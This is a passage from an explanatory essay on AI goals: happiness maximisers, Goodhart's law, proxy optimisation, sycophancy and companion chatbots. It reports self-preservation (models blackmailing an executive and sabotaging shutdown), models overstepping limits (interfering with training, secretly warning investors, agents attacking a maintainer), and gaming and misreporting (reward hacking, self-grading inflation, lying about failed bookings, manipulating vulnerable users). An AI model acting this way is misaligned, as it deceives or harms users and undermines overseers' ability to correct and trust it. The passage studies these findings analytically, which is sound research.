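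The reply also shows where Loosemore's argument is weak. A machine that knows it is fallible should doubt its factual beliefs, such as the belief that people in jars would be happy. If its engineers tell it that they also wanted people to be free, it can agree that they did, and even that they made a mistake in building it. It can then carry on without contradiction, because its goal is to maximise happiness, not to do what the engineers wanted. It might well redesign itself to reason better, but like Omohundro's chess robot, it would have a reason to keep its goal.

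For the same reason, Loosemore has a good answer if the engineers build the machine to care about their intentions from the start. The standard reply shows that understanding does not guarantee good motives, but it does not show that good motives are especially hard to produce.

In *Maverick Nannies and Danger Theses* (2015), the AI researcher Kaj Sotala, who had himself defended the gloomier view, tries to separate these claims. He describes how a programmer might test a developing AI by asking it to put a red block on a green one, turn off the lights, and write a sonnet. Each request requires the machine to work out what she means. Sotala accepts Loosemore's point that a machine capable of reading "make people happy" as an order to drug everyone would have gone wrong long before, perhaps by writing a sonnet when asked to stack the blocks. He concludes that the dopamine drip is very unlikely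 as a literal prediction, though it can help show beginners that a short sentence doesn't capture everything people value.

Sotala then distinguishes two theses. The Indifference Thesis is that an AI can harm people without being hostile, simply by not caring about some things they care about. He expects most people to agree, since builders destroy ants' nests without hating ants. The Difficulty Thesis is that making an AI care about human values in the right way is so hard that even careful engineers may fail. Stories about jars support the Indifference Thesis but give little support to the Difficulty Thesis.

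He defends only a weaker version of the Difficulty Thesis, that human values are harder to learn and adopt than most other concepts. One of his reasons is that people may rely on a source of information that machines lack. He once spoke to someone with strong psychopathic traits who had believed, until a rather late age, that people who were hurt cried deliberately, to get sympathy. This person was popular, even charismatic, and realised the mistake only when a romantic partner cried over something real. A machine might similarly behave well for years while badly misunderstanding what people feel. It would probably correct the mistake eventually, but by then it might have settled on other values and use its better understanding to deceive people.

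Another reason is that many people may behave decently only because others would punish them if they didn't. A machine could likewise learn that kindness is useful while engineers are watching it, and stop being kind once it was powerful enough not to need their approval. Engineers could not solve this by making every value a final goal, because some values need to change with circumstances. Property rights, for example, have had to change with inventions such as the aeroplane, which forced people to rethink who owned the air above a field.

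Sotala seems right that the difficulty lies in the machine's motives. Tests like the programmer's can show that a machine understands people, but one with bad motives could pass every test. Sotala had become less pessimistic, though, partly because learning systems had turned out to pick up complex human concepts as a by-product of simple tasks. He thought careful researchers could probably solve the problem.

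### What language models change

In Hibbard's first design, a simple recogniser determined what a much cleverer machine valued. With a language model, a user states the goal in ordinary words, and the model interprets it using what it has learned from human writing. A model asked to make the people of a town happy would be very unlikely to propose molecular smileys, because it can interpret the request correctly.

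The philosophers Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini argued in 2023 that moral understanding makes language models safer. According to Thorstad's *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, they stress that the models show a consistently high degree of it and are therefore much less likely to exploit a badly worded goal.

Thorstad tested this with an example of Russell's, in which a future AI is told to cure cancer as quickly as possible because someone dies of it every 3.5 seconds. Within weeks, the AI has given everyone tumours, because that is the fastest way to run its trials. Thorstad asked GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer with this one aim, and it listed sensible strategies. When he asked whether it would consider giving everyone tumours, it refused, answering that its purpose would be to save lives without needless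 harm.

GPT-4o was not among the best models even when Thorstad used it, and its answer is now dated. The answer is still good evidence against the idea that a machine must interpret its instructions like a badly written computer program. It is much weaker evidence of how a model would act, because Thorstad named the outrageous plan himself and asked the model to assess it. The model never had to choose between an easy way to meet its target and what its user wanted.

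Models face that choice in programming tasks, and have sometimes chosen badly. In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), METR, a nonprofit organisation that tests AI systems, described how OpenAI's model o3 cheated on tasks that a computer scored automatically. When asked to make a program faster, for example, it tampered with the clock that timed the program. The model pursued the score even though it understood what the instruction meant. When METR asked whether such behaviour matched what the user intended, o3 said no ten times out of ten.

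The rogue agents of July 2026 may be a more serious case, since presumably nobody meant them to break into another company's systems.

Language models have therefore shown that Hibbard and Loosemore were right that machines would understand what instructions mean, and much earlier than most people expected. They have not shown that this understanding controls behaviour. Whether a model acts on the intended meaning of an instruction seems to depend on what its training rewarded, and a model can do so in conversation but fail to when a program scores its work.

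If a language model told to maximise happiness refuses to put people in jars because they value their freedom, it may be a much better machine, but it is not a pure happiness maximiser.

### Whose happiness, and how to add it up

Even a machine that understood happiness perfectly, measured it without error and sincerely pursued it would have to combine the happiness of different people. For example, if four people's happiness is 9, 7, 6 and 2 on a scale from 0 to 10, their total is 24 and their average is 6.

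A machine that maximises average happiness can raise the average to 22 / 3 = 7.33 by killing the fourth person, even though the others become no happier. A machine that maximises total happiness would not do this, because the total would fall to 22. It would do better to replace all four people with twelve minds whose happiness is 5 each, if it could make them from the same resources, because the total would rise to 60. The machine that maximises the average would not make that replacement, since the average would fall to 5.

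Both machines are doing what they were told to do. Hibbard warned in his 2001 article that maximising average happiness might reinforce behaviour that caused the deaths of unhappy people. He wanted machines to love people as a mother loves her children, valuing each of them and giving the most attention to those who need it most.

By 2014 he had returned to an average, but with safeguards. It covers only the people who exist when the machine makes its choice, and anyone who dies still counts, with a score of 0. The table applies this rule to the four people's happiness. In its last row, the machine creates the twelve minds without killing anyone, but diverts so many resources to them that the original four fall to 1 each.

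| Outcome | Average | Total | Average under Hibbard's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four people at 9, 7, 6 and 2 | 6 | 24 | 6 |
| The fourth person killed | 7.33 | 22 | 5.5 |
| All four replaced by twelve minds at 5 | 5 | 60 | 0 |
| Twelve minds at 5 beside the original four at 1 | 4 | 64 | 1 |

Hibbard's rule blocks all three changes. A ban on killing would block the first two but allow the third, which gives the highest total. The ban also would not stop a machine that maximised the average from letting the fourth person die of a treatable illness. Engineers could forbid neglect as well, but the machine would still gain by getting round the rules, which was Hibbard's original complaint about laws.

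His rule works only because nobody can score below 0. If the scale had negative scores for misery and the fourth person scored −2, the average of the four would be 5, and killing the fourth would raise it to 5.5 even with the dead counted at 0. A designer who wanted the machine to account for extreme suffering would therefore need another way to protect the people who suffered most.

A machine could instead help the worst-off person first, an idea associated with the philosopher John Rawls. But if it maximised the happiness of the least happy living person, it could raise the minimum from 2 to 6 by killing the fourth person. If it counted the dead as 0, the minimum would stay at 0 after the first death, and the machine would have no reason to help anybody. Hibbard chose a compromise that gives more weight to gains for people with low scores while still counting everyone.

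Some philosophers would reject creating the twelve minds on principle. Jan Narveson argued in 1973 that we have a moral duty to make people happy, but not to create more happy people. On this view, the twelve lose nothing if nobody creates them, so their happiness can't make up for what the four lose. Other philosophers think a large, flourishing future population would make the world better, and that Narveson's view wrongly leaves this out. But they have to say when adding happy minds stops making the world better. With a happiness of 0.01 each, 6,100 minds would have a total of 61, slightly more than the twelve. The philosopher Derek Parfit called the general form of this result the repugnant conclusion.

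The twelve minds could be computer programs, in which case a machine that took "human" to mean only biological people would not count their happiness. Muehlhauser and Louie Helm imagined a machine that filled the universe with trillions of digital minds, each repeating a single pleasant experience. A machine that counted only biological people would gain nothing by doing this. But it would also ignore the suffering of any digital mind that could suffer, and it might count a person as lost if she gradually replaced parts of her brain with electronics.

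Hibbard suggests letting the people who already count decide by consensus whom to admit at each update. His rule gives everybody's scores equal weight, so each newcomer would slightly dilute everyone else's influence. If the four admitted the twelve, the twelve would have three-quarters of the weight in the machine's decisions. The machine itself would gain nothing by creating them, but anyone who could create minds that shared their own values would have a way to steer it.

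## What happens when a measure of wellbeing is optimised?

A machine can pursue happiness only as far as it can tell how happy people are, so the dispute over smiling faces is one case of a wider problem. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, then an adviser at the Bank of England, observed that statistical patterns tend to break down when policymakers use them to control the economy. Other writers turned this into Goodhart's law, which the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern popularised in the words "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

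The popular wording of Goodhart's law is too strong, because many measures stay useful after they become targets. Schools that aim for better exam results, for example, usually teach their pupils something. A machine that pursued high happiness scores might leave people slightly less happy than the scores suggested, or it might ruin their lives. The outcome depends on why the scores differ from people's actual happiness.

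### Luck, extremes and tampering

Suppose the town's machine tries out 100 policies and keeps the one with the highest survey score. That policy is probably good, but its score is probably also partly due to luck, because survey answers contain random errors. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) point out in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* that every inexact measure has this problem. If the true differences between policies have a variance of 4, the errors have a variance of 1, and both follow bell curves, then a policy that scores 5 points above average is really about 4 points above it (5 × 4/5). The chosen policy will probably turn out slightly worse than its score, but it was still the best choice the machine could make.

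Optimisation does more harm when it pushes people into conditions where nobody has checked the measure. People who laugh 20 times a day are probably happier than people who laugh twice, but that doesn't mean someone who laughs 2,000 times a day is happier still. A doctor would suspect an illness. *Embedded Agency* (2019) notes that this failure is harder to anticipate than bad luck, because behaviour changes sharply once the system leaves familiar conditions.

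A machine can also raise the measure without affecting what it is meant to measure. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a teacher who alters pupils' marks, which doesn't improve their learning. The town's machine could rewrite survey answers or discourage unhappy residents from replying.

People may distort the measure as well. In a possibly untrue story, the British authorities in colonial India offered a reward for dead cobras, and some people bred cobras to collect it. If the machine sent the most money to the unhappiest streets, residents would have a reason to exaggerate their unhappiness.

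### Improving lives or improving the reports

The following illustration shows how a machine might choose between helping people and tampering with the measure. The machine has 100 units of effort. It spends w of them on improving people's lives and the remaining m on inflating the reports:

true wellbeing = 10√w

reported wellbeing = 10√w + km

The square root represents the diminishing returns of honest work, which arise because the machine deals with the easiest problems first. To maximise reported wellbeing, the machine compares what one more unit of effort would add in each use. One more unit of honest work adds about 5/√w to reported wellbeing, and one more unit of inflation adds k. The two are equal when w = 25/k².

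| k | Effort on lives (w) | Effort on reports (m) | True wellbeing | Reported wellbeing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 25 | 75 | 50 | 125 |
| 2 | 6.25 | 93.75 | 25 | 212.5 |

At k = 0.5 the machine is perfectly honest, although nothing in its goal rewards honesty. At k = 2 it spends nearly all its effort on the reports. People are then a quarter as well off as under the honest machine, but the reports show them as more than twice as well off.

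A machine can also start cheating because it has more effort to spend, even if the measure is no easier to inflate. Suppose k is still 0.5, but the machine has 400 units of effort. It spends the first 100 on improving people's lives and the other 300 on inflating the reports, because another unit spent on people's lives would then add less than the 0.5 it gains from inflating the reports. True wellbeing stays at 100 while reported wellbeing rises to 250. If the machine had spent all 400 units on people's lives, true wellbeing would have been 200. A test on a weak machine may therefore be a poor predictor of how a stronger one will behave.

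Inspectors could leave inflation possible as long as they made it difficult enough to keep k at or below 0.5 with 100 units of effort, or 0.25 with 400 units.

In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting (2026) gave two small language models a similar choice. Wireheading means tampering with one's own reward, and the name comes from experiments in which rats with electrodes in their brains stimulated themselves compulsively instead of seeking food. The models did a task and then graded their own work. In one version of the experiment, this grade was the reward, while in another the reward depended only on an outside score.

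On a summarising task, the model that set its own reward soon gave itself about 0.95 out of 1, while its actual score stayed around 0.05. A model that was scored externally from the start and didn't grade itself actually scored about 0.20. Models that graded themselves for no reward overrated their summaries by about 0.55, compared with 0.92 when the grade was the reward. Nothing else differed between those two versions, so control over the reward must have caused the increase.

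The models inflated their grades much less on a clearer task, deciding whether film reviews were positive. One model kept getting about 75% of its sums right while inflating its grades, so cheating did not always replace doing the task. These were small models with an unusually easy way to cheat, and a larger one might behave better or cheat more subtly.

### What the measure leaves out

A machine can do harm without tampering if its measure leaves out something that people value. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves a theorem about when this happens. In its model, people value several attributes of the world, and limited resources force trade-offs between them. A robot changes the world step by step to increase a proxy that covers only some of these attributes.

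Their main example is a system that recommends content online. People value its advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the wellbeing of the community. The true value is the sum of these four, and their squares cannot add up to more than 100. Revenue is easy to measure and wellbeing is very hard, so the designers tell the system to maximise revenue plus quality. The table shows one path the system could take from a starting point chosen for illustration.

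| Stage | Revenue | Quality | Diversity | Wellbeing | Proxy | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The designers would be right to be pleased at the midpoint, because improving the neglected revenue and quality was worth the loss in diversity and wellbeing. But the proxy doesn't count diversity or wellbeing, so the system keeps reducing them even after the losses outweigh the gains, and the proxy rises throughout.

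The loss in the table is limited because the system gains nothing by pushing diversity or wellbeing below zero. The theorem describes when there is no such limit. For any level of true value u, a robot that fully optimises any incomplete proxy will eventually bring the true value down to u or below if two conditions hold. The first is that, for every level of true value, the possible states worth at least that much form a compact set. Loosely, this means that changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or bad. The second is that at least one omitted attribute can fall low enough.

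If a happiness maximiser relied on surveys, the omitted attributes would include any unhappiness the questions missed and everything people value besides happiness. The theorem assumes that the robot never stops optimising and that nobody corrects it. Under those assumptions, it holds however the robot optimises and whichever attributes the designers leave out.

*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) shows that a proxy can register everything people value in a simplified form and still fail if it weighs those things wrongly. The paper reports a criticism by a researcher named Neth that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider only proxies that ignore something entirely. Its own example is a restaurant run by a machine whose goal includes both the number of meals and the satisfaction of customers. The machine might buy the cheapest ingredients and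 sacrifice satisfaction completely, because that is the best trade under its weights.

The harm from wrong weights depends on the available trade-offs. Suppose people value each meal at 1 and each unit of satisfaction at 2, but the machine reverses the weights. If meals and units of satisfaction can add up to at most 10, the machine produces 10 meals and no satisfaction, which is worth 10 to people when they could have had 20. If instead the squares of the two can add up to at most 100, the machine produces about 8.9 meals and 4.5 units of satisfaction, which is worth 17.9 to people out of a possible 22.4. People lose half of the possible value in the first case but only a fifth in the second, where each extra meal means giving up more satisfaction than the one before.

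Cross and colleagues also show that a machine's scores can match people's for almost every outcome and still lead to disaster. In their example, a machine controls two railway switches with four possible combined settings. It scores three of the settings exactly as people do, the highest at 0.9, but gives a score of 1 to the fourth, which makes two trains crash. A perfect optimiser would always choose the crash, though a weak one might rarely do so.

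This proves that such a machine could exist, but not that training is likely to produce one. Cross and colleagues say so and add that the most natural proxies would probably be much better.

### How much optimisation is too much?

Some errors stay harmless however hard a machine optimises. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, write the measure as M = G + ξ, where G is the true goal and ξ (xi) is the error. If both follow bell curves, and the goal varies more than the error, then among cases where the measure exceeds a high threshold m, the goal averages about

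(a + c) / (a + b + 2c) × m

where a is the variance of the goal, b the variance of the error, and c their covariance, which says how far they rise and fall together. With a = 4, b = 1 and c = 0, raising the threshold by one point still raises the goal by 0.8. They call this benign, because the goal keeps improving even though the measure becomes less and less useful for telling the top cases apart.

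Raising a measure can lower the goal it stands for if enormous errors are possible and tend to occur where the goal is low. Majka and El-Mhamdi give an example in which the goal sinks towards its minimum as the measure rises. People who misremember their week probably make harmless errors. A machine that could rewrite their answers would introduce the dangerous kind, because rewriting could produce a far higher score than making people happier could. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) suggests that the dangerous case may apply to almost any algorithm that changes its complex environment.

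Experiments with language models have found a turning point. Developers often train a reward model, a program that predicts how much people would like an answer, and then train the language model to score well with it. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), one large reward model stood in for human judgement and smaller ones learned to imitate it. When the researchers picked answers that a small model scored highly, the large model's score first rose and then fell. For a method that picks the best of several answers, the change in the large model's score was roughly

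d(α − βd)

where d measures how far the chosen answers have moved from the language model's usual ones, and the researchers estimated α and β from the results. The score is highest at d = α/2β and is back where it started at d = α/β. Further optimisation makes the answers worse than if nobody had optimised them at all. The language models were too weak to manipulate the reward model deliberately, and the paper warns that the formula may fail for models that can.

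*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) studies goals defined purely by outcomes, as a happiness maximiser's would be. It compares two machines that know nothing about what people want. One behaves at random and is useless but almost harmless, like a robot with an untrained controller that falls over and lies there. The other is extremely capable and pursues an arbitrary goal, which might lead it to rearrange the whole world. The paper counts an outcome as catastrophic if it is worse than a threshold set between the results of these two machines.

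Under certain conditions, a capable enough machine with a fixed goal of this kind provably tends to cause a catastrophe, unless its designers supply an impractically large amount of information about what people value. Limiting the machine's capability by the right amount prevents this and also produces valuable results.

Finding the right amount of optimisation is difficult. Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that nobody can locate the point where optimising a proxy goes wrong in advance, because that would take a mathematical description of what people really want, and anyone who had one could use it instead of the proxy. They recommend stopping early enough to leave a safety margin, which is sensible but leaves the size of the margin open. They also treat the dangerous kind of error as a plausible default for general-purpose AI. This is more doubtful, since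 they acknowledge that the proofs cover only particular families of distributions.

One way to limit optimisation is to have the machine choose at random from, say, its top 10% of plans instead of taking the best one. Researchers call this design a quantilizer, and Cross and colleagues suggest it as a safer alternative. Suppose a machine has 1,000 plans and wrongly gives its highest score to a single disastrous one. A maximiser is certain to choose that plan, while a quantilizer has a 1 in 100 chance of doing so. Over 100 such choices, however, the quantilizer's chance of at least one disaster rises to about 63%.

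Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell offer two other remedies. The robot could leave unchanged everything its proxy omits, so that any gain in the proxy is a real gain. This is hard when nobody can list everything omitted. Alternatively, people could keep updating the proxy to cover whatever matters most at the time. In the recommendation example, they would switch the system to diversity and wellbeing soon after the midpoint. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that regular updates guarantee improvement, up to a point, if the robot wastes nothing and does not change the world faster than people can react. The robot must also let people change its proxy, which a happiness maximiser with a fixed goal would have a reason to prevent.

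### Facebook changes its target

Facebook has changed the proxy it optimises several times. In the 2019 *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, LeCun wrote that the company had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier and had stopped using time spent in the app as a criterion about two years earlier. Both measures had obvious weaknesses, because people click on misleading headlines and can spend hours on things they later wish they had skipped.

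In January 2018 Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that the news feed would favour "meaningful social interactions", mainly with friends and family. He expected people to spend less time on Facebook as a result, but said the time they did spend would be more valuable. This goal was much closer to a measure of wellbeing than clicks were.

But Facebook still needed a numerical score to rank posts. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021, from leaked documents, that a like was worth one point, an emoji reaction five and a significant comment 30. Outrage attracts reactions and comments too. According to the documents, European political parties complained that the change rewarded attacks on opponents, and one Polish party's staff estimated that the negative share of their posts had risen from 50% to 80%. They had adapted to the reward, as the cobra breeders had. Facebook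 later reduced the weight of the angry emoji in stages, and cut it to zero in 2020.

This is good evidence that the measure changed what some people posted, but weaker evidence that it made users unhappier, since politics was becoming angrier for other reasons too. A randomised experiment by the economist Hunt Allcott and colleagues comes closer to showing a cause. They paid some American users to leave Facebook for four weeks before the 2018 midterm elections. Those users' reported wellbeing rose slightly, by about 0.09 standard deviations, compared with people who stayed. The experiment tested Facebook as a whole, so it doesn't show how much of the effect came from the ranking.

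Facebook's record partly supports both LeCun and Russell. LeCun stressed how readily companies correct a bad objective, while Russell stressed how easily they adopt one. Russell added that the platform was powerful even though it wasn't very clever, because it reached billions of people for hours every day. Facebook did correct its mistakes, but it took more than two years to stop giving anger extra weight, and by then the political parties had changed how they campaigned.

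### A chatbot that tried too hard to please

OpenAI made a similar mistake in April 2025 and corrected it much faster. On 25 April it released an update that made GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, more sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

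Part of the cause was that the company had added a new measure of satisfaction, users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, to the rewards it used in training. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes the company's explanation that the changes weakened the main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". The ratings had some use, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but a user can easily like an answer at first and regret acting on it a month later.

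A second measure offers little protection if it shares the weaknesses of the first. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that some testers thought the updated model seemed slightly off, but that OpenAI released it because trials with users went well. Those trials relied on users' immediate reactions, as training had, so they favoured the update for much the same reason.

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) had shown how training on such ratings could go further. The researchers took a small language model that already had safety training and rewarded it for getting a thumbs-up from users simulated by other language models. In one setting, the users talked to the chatbot as if it were a therapist, often about wanting to do something harmful, such as taking drugs. Some rated the chatbot highly if it encouraged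 them, and it soon learned to encourage them.

The model learned this even when only 2% of users responded well to encouragement. It picked up clues about who those users were and gave everyone else sensible advice. Targeting earns better ratings because flattery that annoys most people would lower the average if everyone received it. Suppose encouragement gains a thumbs-up from 2 users in 100 and loses one from each of the other 98. Encouraging everyone would mean a net loss of 96 thumbs-up, while encouraging only the 2 would gain 2.

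The usual safeguards worked poorly. Adding ordinary safety examples made little difference to the therapy chatbot, even when they were as much as 75% of the training data. In another setting, the model had to book travel with a tool that failed, and it learned to tell users the booking had succeeded. When the researchers used a second model to remove harmful conversations from training, the lying stopped, but the model learned to talk people out of travelling instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed no change.

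When the researchers let the therapy model write out its reasoning, it nearly always justified harmful advice as good for the user. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that this reasoning may not reveal what produced the advice. But the finding shows that a system can learn to describe manipulation as kindness without anyone telling it to.

The study's obvious weakness is that every user was simulated, and some of the simulated preferences were unrealistic. Nobody knows whether 2% of real users would reward a chatbot for encouraging them to take drugs. But the study does show that the average rating can hide serious harm to a small group, which at 2% of 500 million users would be 10 million people.

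### Do chatbots make people less lonely?

Reducing loneliness is a better target than getting a thumbs-up, because loneliness is part of wellbeing, though researchers have to measure it with questionnaires. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024) describes an experiment in which people talked to a companion chatbot every day for a week. They felt less lonely after each session, and on most days they were less lonely than a comparison group. Loneliness also fell in the comparison group, so people probably would have reported some improvement without the chatbot. The analysis included only those who finished the week, which may have left out people who disliked the chatbot.

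*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) describes a longer and larger trial by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), in which 981 people exchanged more than 300,000 messages with ChatGPT over four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to use text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and to have personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. They measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot, and problematic use.

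People who used the chatbot more each day were lonelier and more dependent on it, and they spent less time with others. This is only a correlation, because the researchers did not assign people to use the chatbot more or less. Lonely people may have had more reason to talk to it.

The random assignment does support some less dramatic conclusions about causes. Compared with open-ended conversations, personal ones left people slightly lonelier but tended to make them less dependent. A company that optimised for low dependence might therefore increase loneliness a little, and one that optimised for low loneliness might increase dependence. Since everyone in the trial used a chatbot, we can't tell from it whether they would have been better off without one.

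*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) addresses that question by including a group with no AI. Its 183 participants spent ten minutes a day for three weeks either chatting with Replika, a companion app, or playing word games. Overall, the chatbot had no significant effect on their social lives. People who saw it as more humanlike reported that it affected their relationships more, but this is also a correlation, because the researchers did not control how people saw it.

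Ten minutes a day is also far less than the heaviest users spend. Together, the trials suggest that a chatbot can relieve loneliness for an hour or so, and that moderate use over a few weeks does most people little good or harm. They provide almost no evidence about the effects of years of heavy use, which an app that maximised daily relief might encourage.

Some researchers score AI models on how well their answers support human wellbeing. The Flourishing AI Benchmark, from 2025, tests models with questions covering seven areas, including relationships, health, and meaning and purpose, and other language models judge the answers. The best of 28 models scored 72 out of 100. The benchmark combines the seven area scores with a geometric mean, so high scores in some areas cannot easily make up for a low score in another. A model that scored 90 in six areas and 10 in the seventh would have an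 ordinary average of 79 but a geometric mean of 66.

This helps prevent the failure in the restaurant example, where the machine sacrificed one good entirely for another. But the benchmark measures what a model says about living well, not how its users' lives go. A chatbot trained to do well on it might give wise answers about friendship and still keep its users up all night.

### Domination, dependence or bad service?

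The flattering version of GPT-4o mainly served users badly, though it may have been dangerous for some of them. The model had no way to stop OpenAI from withdrawing it, and users could complain or go elsewhere. OpenAI had more power than the model, because it could change how a product behaved towards hundreds of millions of people without asking them, although bad publicity and competition gave it good reasons to listen to them.

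Dependence is a separate harm, because people can come to rely on a system that does nothing wrong. *The AI Risk Spectrum* uses the term enfeeblement for the effect of depending on AI for thinking people used to do themselves. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* adds that handing over decisions doesn't by itself disempower people, since they may still be able to replace the system or take the decisions back. For example, a traveller who always uses satellite navigation has lost a skill but still controls the journey.

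Dependence can turn someone else's power into domination by making that person hard to leave. In February 2023 the company behind Replika, an AI companion app, removed erotic role play. Many users said that their companions had become cold overnight, and some described the change as a bereavement. The company restored the feature for existing users the following month. It had always been able to alter the companions, but that power mattered far more to users who had come to love them.

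In Williams and colleagues' simulations, the model singled out the users it could influence most easily and steered their choices, in ways that standard tests often missed. Manipulating real people this way would be worse than giving them bad service. If a company profited from the ratings, it would be fair to call this exploitation, even though the model gained nothing it could enjoy.

People could still correct all these systems. Facebook could cut the weight of angry reactions to zero, and OpenAI could withdraw an update within days of noticing its effects. If a happiness maximiser stopped its engineers from changing its measure, they could not correct a badly chosen survey question, and the machine could govern people's lives by it for as long as it ran.

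## Do today's AI systems seek power, and where would they have learned it?

OpenAI could withdraw its flattering chatbot in 2025 because the chatbot did not resist. That same year, researchers reported experiments in which language models did resist, by blackmailing the person who planned to switch them off or by sabotaging the shutdown. In 2026 it emerged that AI agents at OpenAI and at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had broken into other organisations' computers without either company intending it.

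All of these systems took some kind of power that nobody had given them, but that doesn't show they wanted power. A model might resist shutdown to finish its work, because it is copying something in its training text, or because training has taught it to aim for high scores. It might also want power for its own sake. The evolutionary argument gives no reason to expect that motive, though training could produce it by accident, as Turner suggests.

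### Blackmail at an invented company

Anthropic published the best-known of these experiments, *Agentic Misalignment*, in June 2025. The researchers gave a language model the job of handling email at a fictional company and let it send messages without approval. The emails revealed that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down at 5 p.m. that day. In many runs, the model threatened to expose the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown.

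The researchers tested 16 leading models from several companies, and VentureBeat reported that the highest blackmail rate was 96%. One model wrote that blackmail was risky and unethical, then chose it anyway as the most effective way to get a delay. Some models used blackmail when the only threat was their own replacement, which looks more like a survival instinct than a way to complete a task. When the researchers removed every threat to the models and their goals, the models behaved harmlessly, with one exception.

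Anthropic's researchers deliberately limited the models' choices in this scenario, as Fortune (2025) reported, and they said that leading models would normally refuse harmful requests. A real assistant would usually have more options, such as complaining to someone else. The 96% blackmail rate comes from one artificial crisis, so it is a poor guide to how often AI assistants in real offices will resort to blackmail.

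Claude Opus 4 also blackmailed the executive in 55% of the runs in which it wrote that the situation was real, but in under 7% of those in which it wrote that this was a test. Staged tests may therefore make models look better than they are, because a model may behave well when it recognises the test. The comparison doesn't prove this, because the researchers did not control what the model concluded.

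Newer Claude models do much better in the blackmail scenario. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) reports on a search for other failures. In one scenario, the model under test is a research agent at an AI laboratory that is about to train a model in a way that might remove its ability to withdraw consent. The agent has protested, and the project leader has overruled it.

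Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the training in 19 of 20 runs and hid this in 11 of them. The other 11 models hid their interference in only one of 220 runs, but many interfered openly, as Claude Opus 4.6 did in 13 of 20 runs. In another scenario, GPT-5.5 discovered that a company founder was hiding a payment to himself. In one run, it secretly warned his investors even though he had told it to stop.

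The models in these scenarios seem to have acted on moral objections and gained nothing for themselves. Many people would approve of warning the investors. But a system that overrides its user whenever it judges him to be wrong takes over decisions that were his. A happiness maximiser might gain power in the same way, by overruling people for their own good.

Lynch and colleagues looked for scenarios that would produce failures, and often adjusted the details to suit particular models, so readers can't use their figures to rank the models. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote in 12 of its 20 runs that it might be in a test. It hid its sabotage in seven of those 12 runs and in four of the other eight. Suspecting a test doesn't seem to have made much difference, but 20 runs are too few to be sure.

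They also mention a case outside the laboratory. A volunteer who helps maintain matplotlib, a widely used software library, rejected code from an autonomous agent. The agent then published a personal attack on him to pressure him to change his mind.

### Refusing to stop

Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous behaviour in AI, ran a simpler test in May 2025. It asked models to solve a series of maths problems, warned them that a shutdown might come partway through, and told them to allow it. Most models complied in all 100 of their runs, but OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown in seven. Live Science reported the result under the headline *OpenAI's 'smartest' AI model was explicitly told to shut down — and it refused*, although this happened in only 7% of o3's runs.

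Thorstad's *Revisiting the shutdown problem* discusses a larger study of 13 models by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues. When the instructions did not tell the models to allow the shutdown, the three most capable, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted it in 88% to 95% of runs. Adding that instruction reduced the rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2% when the researchers told it that shutting down mattered more than any other instruction.

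Thorstad finds the high rates unsurprising, since the models had a task to finish and no reason to think the shutdown would do more than interrupt it. He adds that the task involved no serious harm, that this was one study of one task, and that the problem was largely with Grok 4. His point about Grok 4 holds only where the instructions told models to comply with shutdown. Without that instruction, two of OpenAI's models resisted nearly every time, and people using agents won't always think to include it.

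Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* investigates why models resist shutdown. The researchers rebuilt Palisade's test for Gemini 2.5 Pro and applied a stricter standard, counting the model as compliant only if it proceeded directly to the shutdown. The table shows how often the model complied in 1,000 runs of each version of the test.

| Version of the test | Compliance |
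|---|---|
| No advance warning of a shutdown | 7% |
| Warning that a shutdown may come and the model must allow it | 84% |
| Clear statement that the shutdown takes priority over the maths | 100% |
| Same statement, plus news that the shutdown will wipe the model and a newer one will replace it | 100% |
| Shutdown only after the model has finished the maths | 100% |

The researchers also ran the last three versions 500 times each on o3 and o4-mini, which complied every time. If these models had a strong wish to survive, telling them they were about to disappear should have revealed it. Gemini's failures to comply seem instead to have come from uncertainty about which instruction mattered more. In the version with a simple warning, 89% of the runs in which it failed to comply included speculation about whether the shutdown message was part of the puzzle.

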